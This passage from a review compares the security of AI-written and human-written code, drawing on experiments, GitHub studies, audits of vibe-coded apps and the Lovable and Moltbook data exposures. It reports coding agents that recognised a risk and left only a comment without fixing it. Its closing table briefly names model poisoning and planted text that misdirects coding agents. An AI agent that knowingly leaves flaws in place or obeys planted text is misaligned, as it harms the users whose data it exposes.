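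The selection may also bias the comparison against Claude, because this set is drawn from places where older models had failed, whereas The Last Secure Code Benchmark uses places where people had failed. A new model with the same weaknesses as the older ones will compare less well with people here than it would on a random sample. The run is good evidence that some of those weaknesses persist in a newer model, but its 30.2% can't be used as a general rate.

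### Dangerous functions in C

*Human vs AI* (Lee, Ju and colleagues, 2026) used human code that nobody had yet maintained. The code came from answers to 113 questions about C on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. For each question, the study used the first version of the answer that the questioner accepted. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered the same questions three times. All the questions were posted after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers.

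The study counted calls to standard C functions that are dangerous when misused, such as `strcpy`, which copies text without checking that it fits. AI code averaged 1.9 to 2.7 of these calls per file, compared with 0.5 for human code. But people used the functions less safely. Three static analysers flagged 54% of the human calls, compared with 34% of GPT-5's, 42% of Claude's and 44% of Gemini's. There were only 57 human calls, so the smaller gaps with Claude and Gemini could be due to chance.

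Lee and colleagues conclude that AI code is more likely to introduce vulnerabilities because it calls these functions so often. The average AI file contained about three times as many flagged calls as the average human one, but it was also about three times as long. The researchers had asked the models for complete programs, while a Stack Overflow answer can be just the few relevant lines. Per 1,000 lines, the numbers of flagged calls were nearly equal, at about 10 for people and 10 to 12 for the models. As in the larger study, the results for people and models were close in C.

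Some of these mistakes were easier to correct than others. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-5 to revise its code, the number of files with an unsafe `strcpy` fell from 9 to 2. The number with an unsafe `read`, which brings in data from a file or connection, fell only from 13 to 12. They suggest that a model can easily swap in a safer function where one exists, but has more trouble when the code around the call has to change.

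### Programmers with and without an assistant

Programmers often decide what to ask a model for and which suggestions to keep. Experiments can include these choices by giving only some programmers an AI assistant. Two early experiments of this kind, both from 2022, reached different conclusions.

In *Lost at C* (2022), Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues gave students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program in C, and 58 students submitted code that could be analysed. A randomly chosen group received suggestions from an early OpenAI coding model as they typed. This group produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the unassisted students, which the researchers took to mean that the assistant added no new risk. In the assisted group, the students had typed 63% of the bugs themselves, and 36% came from suggestions they had accepted.

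Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, mostly students, up to two hours for a set of short tasks. Of these, 33 could use an assistant built on a stronger OpenAI model, and the other 14 had no assistant. On four of the five tasks that counted, the group with the assistant wrote secure code less often. The shares of secure code with and without the assistant were 21% and 43% for encrypting text, 3% and 21% for signing a message, 12% and 29% for restricting access to one folder, and 36% and 50% for adding a record to an SQL database. People with the assistant were also more likely to believe their code was secure.

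The evidence is weaker than the study's abstract suggests. The comparison group had 14 people, so each person accounts for 7 percentage points. Perry and colleagues call the overall difference significant, but their analysis of all five tasks together gives a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. They also give conflicting figures for the share of the comparison group that wrote code open to SQL injection, with 7% (one person) in the text and 21% (three people) in a table.

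The choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. Perry and colleagues point out that their own C task showed no clear harm from the assistant, and Sandoval and colleagues tested only C. In Perry and colleagues' other four tasks, it was easy to write code that worked but was insecure, for example by using a weak cipher or building a query by joining strings. The shopping list that Sandoval and colleagues' students wrote in C mainly tests careful memory handling. Those students also had far more time and a weaker assistant. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) describes another early experiment that fits the pattern. In it, 25 people worked on two C tasks, and GitHub Copilot was associated with more secure code on the harder task and made no difference on the easier one.

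Jost and colleagues ran a larger experiment with Google's Gemini. They recruited 159 developers, most of them freelancers or company programmers, to build the parts of a Python web application that let people register, log in and manage a list of links. A third worked without AI, a third used the free version of Gemini, and a third used the paid version. The researchers then scored each working program from 0 to 5, with one point for each of five weaknesses it avoided.

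The average scores were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. These differences weren't statistically significant, and all three groups did badly. More experienced programmers wrote somewhat more secure code whichever group they were in.

The results for individual weaknesses varied much more:

| Share of programs with the weakness | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
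|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Forged requests from another site | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Poor input checking | 83% | 90% | 78% |

This SQL injection result is the opposite of what Perry and colleagues found in 2022. The two studies used different tasks and languages, but the change fits Veracode's finding that models now usually avoid this flaw in short functions. Password storage also has a standard solution that a model can supply. Gemini made almost no difference to protection against forged requests, where another website tricks a user's browser into sending a command.

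*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) also found that professional programmers did no better on security with Copilot than without it. Each of the 44 participants did two Java tasks, one with Copilot and one without, and knew that the researchers would assess security. Copilot ran on GPT-4o, an older model, and neither this experiment nor Jost and colleagues' tested a coding agent.

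In the harder task, connecting a program to a Gmail account, Copilot raised the share of participants who got it working from 45% to 91% and cut the average time from 62 minutes to 23. None of the programs in either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot. That standard was too strict to show a difference between the groups, but their individual mistakes were also very similar. In the easier task, setting up an encrypted connection, 19 of 22 people without Copilot and 18 of 22 with it allowed outdated encryption or failed to rule it out. Nobody in either group checked that the server's certificate matched its name. Since Copilot doubled the number of working programs in the harder task, it also doubled the number of insecure programs that somebody could put into use.

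Only two participants deliberately raised security with Copilot. One told it to act as a security expert. It still wrote code that accepted any server's certificate, but corrected this when the participant asked it to check again. Mousavi and colleagues later added a request for a security review to the end of 38 participants' saved chats. Copilot fixed the encryption version in 13 of 14 cases and the missing name check in 42%. In the Gmail task, it didn't mention three of the flaws that every program had.

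## AI-written code in public repositories

The AI-written code in public repositories is code that someone chose to keep, often after editing it. Comparisons of this code with human code give different results from most tests. Two large studies found fewer warnings in AI-written code than in human code from the same projects, but a company that sells AI code review found many more problems in AI-written changes than in human ones.

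### Code with an AI credit in its comments

Programmers sometimes label AI-written code with a comment such as "generated by ChatGPT". In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for such comments up to the end of 2025, using 66 phrases that combined the names of 11 AI tools with words like "by" and "using". They found 44,616 files, but a comment may mention ChatGPT only to explain that the program sends it questions, so they filtered the files and kept 19,816. They then identified the function, class or file each comment referred to. In a manual check, the AI label was right for 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files.

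The human code for comparison came from the same repository and language, from nearby folders where possible, and was usually of similar length. It also had to predate the first known AI commit in that repository. This keeps most hidden AI code out of the human group but also makes the human code older than the AI code.

CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, produced 10.04 alerts per thousand lines of AI code and 13.56 per thousand lines of human code. The rates of high-risk alerts were nearly equal, at 0.514 for AI code and 0.52 for human code.

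Unused code, such as a value that the program stores but never reads, accounted for 51.0% of the alerts on human code and 44.6% of those on AI code. It rarely helps an attacker. Without these alerts, the rates would be roughly 6.6 per thousand lines for human code and 5.6 for AI code, so AI code's rate would be about 16% lower instead of 26%. AI code also contained more comments, which lowers its rate if the line counts include them. For security, the similar rates of high-risk alerts matter more than the difference in the totals.

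The high-risk alerts were more frequent in AI code in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, more frequent in human code in C++, Java and Python, and about equally frequent in TypeScript. Improta and colleagues found nearly the reverse when models rewrote human functions, with the models doing much worse than people in Java and about as well in C. Counting by line doesn't explain the disagreement, because the models in that experiment looked even worse per line.

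AI and human code had somewhat different weaknesses. Poor error handling made up a larger share of the alerts on AI code, and log injection, which models rarely avoided in Veracode's tests, was among the ten most common types of alert on AI code. Human code had relatively more alerts about leaked system information and unreleased resources, and it contained more hard-coded passwords and keys.

Mao and colleagues also found that commits containing AI-written code were smaller than human commits, but the files they touched received more changes over the next 90 days, including slightly more fixes. A minority of commits accounted for most of this extra work. They identified fixes by words such as "fix" in later commit messages, so these include fixes for ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities.

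### Pull requests from five agents

Most of the AI code in that study came from general chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) studied coding agents instead. It covers 37,623 pull requests to popular GitHub projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Five agents opened 33,596 of them, and people opened the other 4,027. The pull requests come from AIDev, a public dataset that identifies agents by their bot accounts, labels and commit metadata (*Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, 2026). All the human pull requests are from projects that also received pull requests from agents.

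Kraishan searched the lines added in 8,933 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript pull requests for text patterns that suggest one of eight weaknesses, such as a password written into the code or a database query built by joining strings. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the pull requests from AI agents and 4.6% of those from humans.

Two of the eight weaknesses account for this difference. Hard-coded credentials appeared in 0.9% of agent requests and 2.2% of human ones, and commands that run text as code appeared in 0.2% of agent requests and 0.8% of human ones. Subtracting both leaves about 1.8% for agents and 1.6% for people. The agents were therefore better at avoiding these two weaknesses, but there is no sign that they were better at avoiding the other six.

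The rate also varied by agent, from 1.6% for Cursor and 2.5% for Codex to 9.5% for Claude Code, about twice the human rate. Claude Code's requests were much larger, with a median of 495 changed lines against 52 for people, so each had more places for a pattern to appear. Per line, Claude Code's rate was still slightly above the human rate, but the difference would usually be considered statistically negligible. The 9.5% also comes from only 241 requests, about 23 of which contained a pattern.

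Another problem with this comparison is that Claude Code's rate includes a much larger share of code that projects never accepted than the human rate does. Among the pull requests whose changes Kraishan's study retrieved, maintainers had merged almost all of those from humans, Codex, Devin and Cursor, but only about three in five of those from Claude Code and Copilot.

| Author | Pull requests | Median lines changed | Merged | Reverted within 90 days of merging |
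|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4,027 | 52 | 76% | 11.5% |
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 63 | 83% | 6.1% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 61 | 54% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 76 | 43% | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 96 | 65% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 495 | 59% | 10.5% |

A revert undoes an earlier change. Codex's revert rate was clearly lower than the human rate and Devin's was clearly higher, while the differences for the other three agents could be due to chance. Kraishan counted a revert when a later commit touched the pull request's most-changed file and had a message typical of a revert. This method can wrongly count commits that undid someone else's change to the same file, and it misses bad code that a maintainer rewrote without such a message. Projects also revert changes for many reasons unrelated to security.

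The median wait for a first human review was 12.6 hours for Claude Code's pull requests and one to four hours for the other agents', probably because Claude Code's were larger. Copilot's received the most human reviews, an average of 3.6 each. The review data don't cover pull requests written by people, so they can't show whether maintainers review agents' code more strictly than people's.

Pattern matching is even cruder than static analysis for finding weaknesses. An early version of one of Kraishan's patterns counted ordinary import lines as unsafe file access, which inflated that category about 150-fold before he corrected it. A more serious problem is that text patterns cannot detect missing checks, such as the folder check that every agent left out of LocalAI in the Last Secure Code Benchmark. Code with a low rate in Kraishan's study could still have many flaws of this kind.

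### Guessing who wrote a vulnerability

Warnings and text patterns are indirect evidence; a more direct approach is to start from known vulnerabilities and find out who wrote the faulty code and who fixed it. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *AI Code in the Wild*, using more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs, along with commits from the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects.

Few of those changes are labeled as human-written or AI-written, so the researchers inferred authorship from the code. They combined five existing detectors of AI-written text into one, which classified 71.8% of files correctly in a test where half the files were human-written.

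According to this method, people introduced more than 75% of the vulnerabilities. In every language, AI's share of the introduced vulnerabilities was larger than its share of the fixes, by 0.4 percentage points in Rust to 7.6 in C#. However, according to a later section of the paper, AI fixed more vulnerabilities than it introduced in 2022 and for most of the following years, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

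The detector is too inaccurate to settle which is right. Its published precision and recall imply that it labels about 29% of human-written files as AI. If AI had written one file in ten, only about a fifth of the files the detector flagged would be AI-written. The paper reports that AI wrote 25% of the Java files and 27% of the C files in popular projects, and that it accounts for less than 25% of the introduced vulnerabilities. The detector could produce all of these figures even if AI had written none of the code. Its error rate may also differ on recent code, because the human-written half of its test data dates from 2008 to 2010.

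The results over time are also implausible. Wang and colleagues put AI's contribution at 60% to 68% throughout 2022, although ChatGPT did not come out until November of that year. In *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a different classifier on matched human and AI functions and estimated that AI wrote about 30% of new Python functions by US contributors at the end of 2024, up from roughly none in 2020.

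Wang and colleagues found that AI and human vulnerabilities were about equally severe, with median scores of 7.0 and 7.1 out of 10. One would expect this similarity if many of the labels were wrong. The study is a good idea, but its evidence on who introduces and who fixes vulnerabilities is nearly useless until someone repeats the study with reliable labels.

### CodeRabbit's higher counts

News reports often cite a finding that AI code has 1.7 times as many problems as human code. It comes from CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025), which compares 320 open-source pull requests that showed signs of AI co-authorship with 150 that did not. The AI group averaged 10.83 issues per request and the other group 6.45. CodeRabbit treated the second group as human-written but acknowledges that it can't guarantee this.

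CodeRabbit sells an AI tool that reviews pull requests, and its post ends by inviting readers to try it. Automated tooling also found the issues in the study, which CodeRabbit sorted into its own categories of logic, maintainability, security and performance. Many of the issues were unrelated to security. Readability problems increased the most, to more than three times the human rate. According to Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts*, security issues were about 1.5 times as common in AI code as in human code overall. CodeRabbit's post gives the higher figure of "up to 2.74×", which is the top of a range.

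The severity ratings look inflated. Help Net Security reports 341 critical issues per 100 AI pull requests and 240 per 100 human ones. If those ratings were right, the average human pull request would contain more than two critical problems, which few maintainers would believe about their own projects.

CodeRabbit also counted issues per pull request. In Kraishan's data, the median pull request from every agent was longer than the human median, and Claude Code's was almost ten times as long. If CodeRabbit's AI pull requests were about 1.7 times as long as the others, the two groups would have about the same number of issues per line.

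CodeRabbit's result is less certain than its statistics make it look, because its method assumes that issues occur independently of one another. If they did, an average of 10.83 issues per pull request would mean that about one request in ten had more than 15, but the actual threshold for the top tenth was 26. Issues therefore cluster in some requests, and with only 150 requests in the human group, a few unusual ones could noticeably shift its average.

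Kraishan's and CodeRabbit's results could both be true of the same code, because Kraishan looked for eight patterns, while CodeRabbit's tool looked for anything a reviewer might complain about. But the 1.7 is a ratio of one vendor's warnings about all kinds of problems, so it shouldn't be quoted as a ratio of vulnerabilities.

### Why tests and public code give different results

Part of the difference comes from the tasks, since unlike security tests, most everyday changes offer little chance to make a security mistake. *The Quiet Contributions* (Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) examined 4,762 pull requests that agents submitted to Python projects and that maintainers merged or closed without comment. In 98.5% of these pull requests, the number of security findings in the project stayed the same. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) scanned 302,579 labelled AI commits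 and found that 1.7% introduced a security issue.

That accounts for the low rates in public code, but people benefit from it too, so it doesn't explain why studies comparing AI-written and human code disagree. AI-written code did no worse overall than human code from the same projects in Mao and colleagues' and Kraishan's studies, but it did clearly worse in Improta and colleagues' Python and Java tests.

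Mao and colleagues suggest that developers may already be revising or rejecting a model's suggestions before committing them. Studies of repositories can't check this, because rejected code never reaches the repository. Experiments give some reason to doubt that developers catch the security flaws. People notice code that doesn't work, but most of the working solutions in the Last Secure Code Benchmark were insecure. Developers would have to review the code for security to remove those flaws, and few of the programmers Mousavi and colleagues studied deliberately tried to improve security with Copilot.

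Human code in the same projects is also reviewed, so review could favour AI code only if maintainers were stricter with it. Codex is the best test of this because it supplied 59% of the agent pull requests that Kraishan searched for suspicious patterns. Maintainers merged Codex requests more often than human ones, and only 5.4% of the Codex requests have review records. Strict review by maintainers can therefore hardly explain why Codex's rate of suspicious patterns was well below the human rate, although the person who started the agent may have checked the work before it became a pull request.

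Hasan and colleagues also found that accepted and rejected pull requests had similar effects on security. Their evidence is limited because nearly all of those requests came from Codex, and maintainers accepted 95.7% of Codex's requests, so there were few rejected ones to compare. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) likewise reports that maintainers merged many flawed security patches from agents.

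Some of the flaws that get through are serious. In one example from Liu and colleagues, Copilot added a feature to a Microsoft data tool that inserted a user-supplied table name directly into an SQL query, the same mistake as in `find_items`. The flaw remained for several weeks until a maintainer rewrote the code. Across all the projects, the AI commits introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed. But Liu and colleagues had no human commits for comparison, and a growing project may well gain more issues than it loses whoever writes the code.

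Agents may also get easier or safer work, a possibility Kraishan says the data can't rule out. Mao and colleagues found that developers committed AI code somewhat less often in the month before a release, which would fit with people keeping AI away from delicate changes. Task size isn't the explanation, because Mao and colleagues compared code of similar length and the agents in Kraishan's study made larger changes than people did. But neither study matched code by purpose, so a function that formats dates could be compared with one that checks passwords.

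Experiments by Jost and colleagues and by Mousavi and colleagues gave all participants the same tasks and found no clear difference in security between AI-assisted and human code. AI-assisted code can therefore be as secure as human code even when the tasks are equally hard, at least when a programmer is closely involved.

### Labelled and hidden AI code

All of these comparisons except Wang and colleagues' depend on people or tools declaring their use of AI, and most AI-written code probably carries no such declaration. In *The AI Attribution Paradox*, Kraishan (2025) studied 14,300 commits whose messages contained terms for AI tools, and only 29.5% of them explicitly credited the AI with the work. The share was 80.5% for Claude and 9.0% for Copilot, so a sample of labelled code overrepresents Claude's work relative to Copilot's.

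The rates are far lower among ordinary pull requests. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) found that among 11 quantum computing projects, the median project disclosed AI use in 0.43% of its 2026 pull requests. Among eight other scientific projects, the median was 4.56%. Actual use is probably much higher, since *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an estimate that 22% to 29% of repositories were using coding agents in February 2026. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found that, among projects whose instructions to agents include rules for commit messages, 7.4% forbid crediting the AI and 3.5% require it.

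Findings also depend on whether researchers sample pull requests or commits. Khosravani and Mockus compared AIDev, the source of Kraishan's pull requests, with their own census of commits. AIDev missed 79% of the projects with identifiable Claude Code commits, while the census missed almost all the projects that used Codex. The agents' pull requests mostly added features, while their direct commits were mostly maintenance. The 459 Claude Code pull requests behind the 9.5% rate are therefore a small and probably unrepresentative sample of that agent's code.

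It isn't clear which way this biases the results, because someone who credits ChatGPT in a comment may be unusually careful, or may be a beginner who pasted in code without understanding it. CodeRabbit also relied on visible signs of AI use and found more problems, so labelling alone doesn't make AI code look good.

Undeclared AI code in the human group shrinks the measured gap by an amount that is easy to estimate. If a share *c* of that group is really AI-written, and the hidden AI code resembles the labelled kind, then

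measured gap = (1 − *c*) × true gap.

With 30% hidden AI code, a study would measure 70% of the true difference.

CodeRabbit's true ratio could therefore be higher than the reported 1.7. If 30% of its 150 "human" requests were AI-written and averaged 10.83 issues, as the AI requests did, the rest would average about 4.6 issues and the ratio would rise to 2.4. The 30% is only an illustration, borrowed from Daniotti and colleagues' estimate for Python functions.

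Hidden AI code is a less likely explanation for Kraishan's result, because it would have to be much worse than labelled AI code to produce the agents' advantage. If we again assume that 30% of the human requests were secretly AI-written, and that people's own requests had the same 2.9% rate of suspicious patterns as the agents', the hidden requests would need a rate of about 8.6% to bring the group's average up to 4.6%. This is possible, because people who paste in AI code without saying so may also be less careful with it, but nobody has measured the rate in hidden AI code.

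Mao and colleagues largely avoid the problem by taking human code from before each project's first known AI commit. Some earlier AI use may have gone undeclared, but probably not enough to matter much. Their result could still depend on which tasks people gave to AI, which output they kept, and who chose to leave a comment. To separate these effects, researchers would have to randomly assign the same open tasks to people and agents in real projects and keep everything both produced, including unmerged code.

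## Applications released without expert review

Most of the projects in these comparisons had maintainers who could reject a change. When one person has an agent build and publish a whole application, the agent also makes decisions that a system designer would otherwise make, including where to store the data, who can read it, and where to keep secret keys. The owner can see that the pages load and the buttons work, but can't see those decisions on the screen.

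Suppose an agent builds the belongings application from scratch. In a traditional design, the browser sends requests to a server program, and only that program can reach the database. Many AI-built applications instead use Supabase, a hosted database service that the browser can contact directly, with a key that every visitor receives. Supabase intends that key to be public, so the protection has to come from row-level security, which is a set of database rules that determine which rows each user may read or change. Without such a rule, a stranger can retrieve everyone's items, and even a perfectly written `find_items` doesn't help because the request never goes through it.

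A trust boundary separates the database from the browser, which a stranger may control. An agent can easily put a check on the wrong side of this boundary, for example by hiding the delete button from ordinary users while the database accepts deletions from anyone. It can also put the secret key for a paid service into code that the browser downloads, where any visitor can find it.

### An audit of 200 applications

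Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) conducted the most thorough study of such applications, *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. They searched GitHub for traces of Claude Code and of Lovable, a platform that builds and publishes applications from plain-language descriptions, and found 74,800 repositories. After removing very small, very large and undocumented projects, they kept those where AI had made the first commit and at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code. Of the 9,041 that remained, 96% were web applications. The median application had 8,254 lines and just over eight days between its first and last commits.

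Only 984 of the web applications were online, and the researchers audited a random 200 of them. Two coding agents, each with two different sets of security instructions, read the code and produced 11,150 reports. The researchers merged duplicates, which left 2,125. Another agent discarded the reports it could not support with evidence, partly by sending harmless probes to the live sites. Two of the researchers then checked the remaining 1,287 by hand and kept the 1,186 that both considered exploitable.

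Deng and colleagues found at least one vulnerability in 182 of the 200 applications (91%), and an average of 5.9 per application across all 200. They rated 18% of the vulnerabilities critical and 47% high. Broken access control, which lets people see or do things they shouldn't, affected 64% of the applications. Injection affected 54%, and faulty login or identity checks affected 52%. One of the live sites belonged to a healthcare provider and exposed a large amount of customer information.

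This is much better evidence than a count of scanner warnings, because people confirmed each flaw. Two outside researchers audited 20 of the applications without seeing the original audit's results and found nothing it had missed. However, the 90% rule only establishes who wrote the code, so it can't show whether anyone read it. Deng and colleagues infer from the short histories that few owners reviewed their applications properly. This is plausible, but an owner who had read every line could have left the same history.

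### How the flaws got in

The researchers also read the code, comments and commit history around each vulnerability to work out how it arose.

| Stage | What went wrong | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Design good enough only for a demonstration | 174 |
| Planning | Insecure instruction from the user | 9 |
| Writing | Agent broke a security rule that nobody had stated | 658 |
| Writing | Agent relied on an invented technical detail | 13 |
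| Revising | Agent added a protection in one place but not in others | 110 |
| Revising | Bug fix weakened a protection | 100 |
| Publishing | Owner didn't take a step that the agent had left to them | 72 |
| Publishing | Temporary code stayed in the finished application | 50 |

In the largest group, the agent omitted protections that nobody asked for, as models also tend to do in tests of single tasks. But 43% of the vulnerabilities arose outside the writing stage, and tests that end after the agent writes one piece of code would miss many of these. In one application, the agent added a key check for new requests but left 11 older entry points without it. In another, the login accepted any password, because the database had no password field yet and the agent had left a note to add the check later. Forgotten notes and other temporary code caused few vulnerabilities, but 90% of them were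 of critical or high severity.

The count of insecure instructions is certainly too low. Repositories rarely contain users' prompts, so the researchers could identify this cause only when a file or comment had preserved the instruction.

To find out what reduces these flaws, Deng and colleagues took 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent to build the same feature again. They ran each task three times under eight conditions, changing one thing at a time from a baseline that used OpenAI's mid-range GPT-5.6-Terra and a short, non-expert request.

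| Condition | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 25.7% |
| Request adds that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Agent has a set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Request asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6-Sol) | 26.2% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6-Luna) | 39.5% |
| Request contains detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

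Mentioning production helped about as much as a full set of security instructions, so the baseline agent could evidently have done better. In 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw came back, the agent had recognised the risk, and often wrote a warning or comment instead of fixing it. The small differences for well-structured code, self-review and the stronger model could be due to chance.

The result for detailed instructions is odd. Deng and colleagues think the agent followed the specification more literally and used less of its own judgement. If the instructions resembled the original design, they may also have steered the agent back towards the original flaw, so I wouldn't read the result as evidence that experts get worse code from agents.

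The replays also counted only the original flaw, and a run that avoided it may have introduced a different one.

### Lovable and Moltbook

In March 2025, Matt Palmer, who worked at Lovable's competitor Replit, noticed that a Lovable-built site gave out the email addresses of about 500 users. He and a colleague then checked the home pages of 1,645 applications from Lovable's showcase, according to his *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025). In 170 of them (10.3%), the row-level security rules were missing or inadequate. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and secret keys for other services.

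Lovable added a security scan that April, but according to Palmer it checked only whether a rule existed, so a rule that let everyone read everything would have passed. The official record, NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), lists the vulnerability as disputed because Lovable holds that each customer is responsible for protecting their application's data. Palmer suspected that many customers didn't know what they had to do, which would weaken Lovable's argument.

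In January 2026, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz browsed Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as ordinary visitors and within minutes found that they could read and change its whole database. Moltbook's founder had said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the exposed data included 1.5 million keys that would have let a stranger post as any agent, 35,000 email addresses, and private messages, some of which contained users' keys for other services. The site's code contained the public key to its database, as the database provider Supabase intends, but the database lacked row-level security, which limits the rows each user can read or change.

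Moltbook's team needed several attempts to fix the problem. They closed the first tables 83 minutes after Wiz reported it, but strangers could still edit posts, and other tables remained open. The team closed the last of them about an hour and a half later.

This exposure happened partly because the agent built a database without access rules and partly because nobody who understood Supabase checked it before launch. Since outsiders found the flaw in minutes, even a short expert review would probably have caught it. Supabase's default settings also made the mistake easier. According to Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, Supabase made new tables reachable from outside by default until 30 October 2026, and existing tables keep their old access. The new default should help both people and agents writing code, unless agents respond to the resulting errors by opening the tables.

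Larger scans suggest that such exposures are still common. The security company UpGuard checked about 300,000 websites that use Supabase and found 16,326 databases that anyone could read, more than half of which contained personal data. *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that UpGuard blames applications built by AI agents, but the scan covered Supabase sites in general, not just AI-built ones.

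KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026), a German analysis of Lovable projects only, reports that 24,664 of 34,545 projects using Supabase sent database records to visitors who had not logged in. Much of this may be harmless, since some records, such as a shop's product listings, are meant to be public. The 7,403 projects (21%) whose records contained email addresses are more worrying, although some of those addresses could be public contact details.

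An internal application with flawless code can still leak its data if it is public by default. The security company Red Access found about 5,000 publicly reachable items with sensitive corporate data among 380,000 built with tools such as Lovable and Replit. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), some of the tools made applications public unless the user changed a setting.

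### CVEs traced to AI tools

Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar is an attempt to count the CVEs caused by AI-written code. According to the project's description, it starts with public security advisories, finds the commit that fixed each vulnerability, and traces the repaired lines back to the commit that introduced them. If that commit carries an AI tool's signature, the project uses a language model to assess whether the commit caused the vulnerability.

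The project had confirmed 74 cases by 20 March 2026. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* rates 14 of them as critical and 25 as high severity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports about 18 cases in 2025, then 6 in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March.

The 74 cases are fewer than 0.2% of the 43,849 advisories the project searched, but that percentage is not a reliable estimate of AI's share of vulnerabilities. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, the project's founder, Hanqing Zhao, calls the 74 a lower bound and not a ratio. The method works only when a vulnerability has a public fix, and the dashboard of Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* gives one for only 24% of advisories. It also relies on a signature that much AI-written code lacks. It cannot detect flaws in closed-source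 websites, and a single CVE number covers all the Lovable applications with inadequate rules.

OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, accounts for more than a quarter of the confirmed cases. It has more than 300 advisories and relies heavily on vibe coding, but the researchers could confirm only about 20 cases because its developers have stripped most of the signatures. Zhao estimates that the true number across open-source software is 400 to 700, but this figure is extrapolated from projects like OpenClaw.

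The rise from January to March could reflect more AI-written code, more signatures or more people looking for flaws. Later counts will be even harder to interpret, because AI now finds vulnerabilities as well as introducing them. In June 2026, 21 organisations reported about 1,500 serious CVEs, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*. Many of those flaws may be in old human-written code.

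### More code, more flaws

Even if AI-written code had fewer flaws per line than human code, the total number of flaws could still rise if there were more code. Among the 200 audited applications, Deng and colleagues found 0.85 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in the smallest (up to 5,000 lines) and 0.22 in the largest (over 20,000). But the largest averaged 12.4 vulnerabilities each, compared with 2.1 for the smallest.

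The number of applications matters in the same way:

total flaws = applications × lines per application × flaws per line

If programmers build 100 applications of 8,000 lines each, with 0.8 flaws per 1,000 lines, the applications contain 640 flaws in total. If people using agents instead build 300 applications of 10,000 lines each, and the rate halves to 0.4, the total rises to 1,200. At the old rate, it would have been 2,400. Halving the rate reduces the total only if the amount of code less than doubles.

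These numbers are invented, but applications are in fact multiplying. Lovable has reported more than 100,000 new applications a day, a figure that Deng and colleagues cite. Harm probably grows more slowly than the number of flaws, since most of these applications never go online and many of those that do will have hardly any users or data.

### Compared with whom?

For a company that would otherwise have hired developers, the relevant comparison is between an AI-built application and one built by an expert team. No such comparison exists for the 200 audited applications. Broken access control affects 64% of them, compared with 3.74% of applications in the statistics Deng and colleagues cite from OWASP, a non-profit that ranks web application risks. They warn against comparing the two figures directly because the data and detection methods differ so much. A fair test would run the same audit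 on human-written applications of similar size and age.

Professional organisations also expose data by mistake. *Massive GovTech breach leaks 42 million documents* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that CitySourced, which makes software for local governments, left a database with 42 million documents open to anyone with a browser. The article does not mention AI. Such cases do not show how often experts make this kind of mistake.

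Programmers working alone may be a closer match. In Jost and colleagues' experiment, at least 96% of the programs that developers wrote without AI had a weakness. That is no better than the 91% in the audit, although the experiment's programs were test exercises not meant for release, and its researchers looked for different flaws. Without AI, a novice would hardly have done better than these developers, and many novices would never have finished an application.

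Those people would otherwise use a spreadsheet, a ready-made service or nothing. If a club secretary would have kept the members' addresses on paper, an application that leaks them creates a new risk, even if a professional's first draft would have leaked them too. If the secretary would have used an established membership service, the application's security should be compared with that service's. Deng and colleagues examined code and live sites but did not survey the owners, so their study can't show how many of the 200 applications replaced something safer.

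## Backdoors, poisoned models and invented packages

The owners of the leaking applications exposed people unintentionally. Harm from AI-written code can also be deliberate, and the person who plans it may be someone other than the project's publisher.

| How the harm gets in | Who intends it | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks a model for malware | The user | Refusals and misuse filters |
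| Someone tampers with a model's training data or weights (the numbers it learns in training) | Whoever tampers | Control of the training data, and models from a traceable source |
| Outside text misdirects a coding agent | Whoever plants the text | Limits on what the agent can do |
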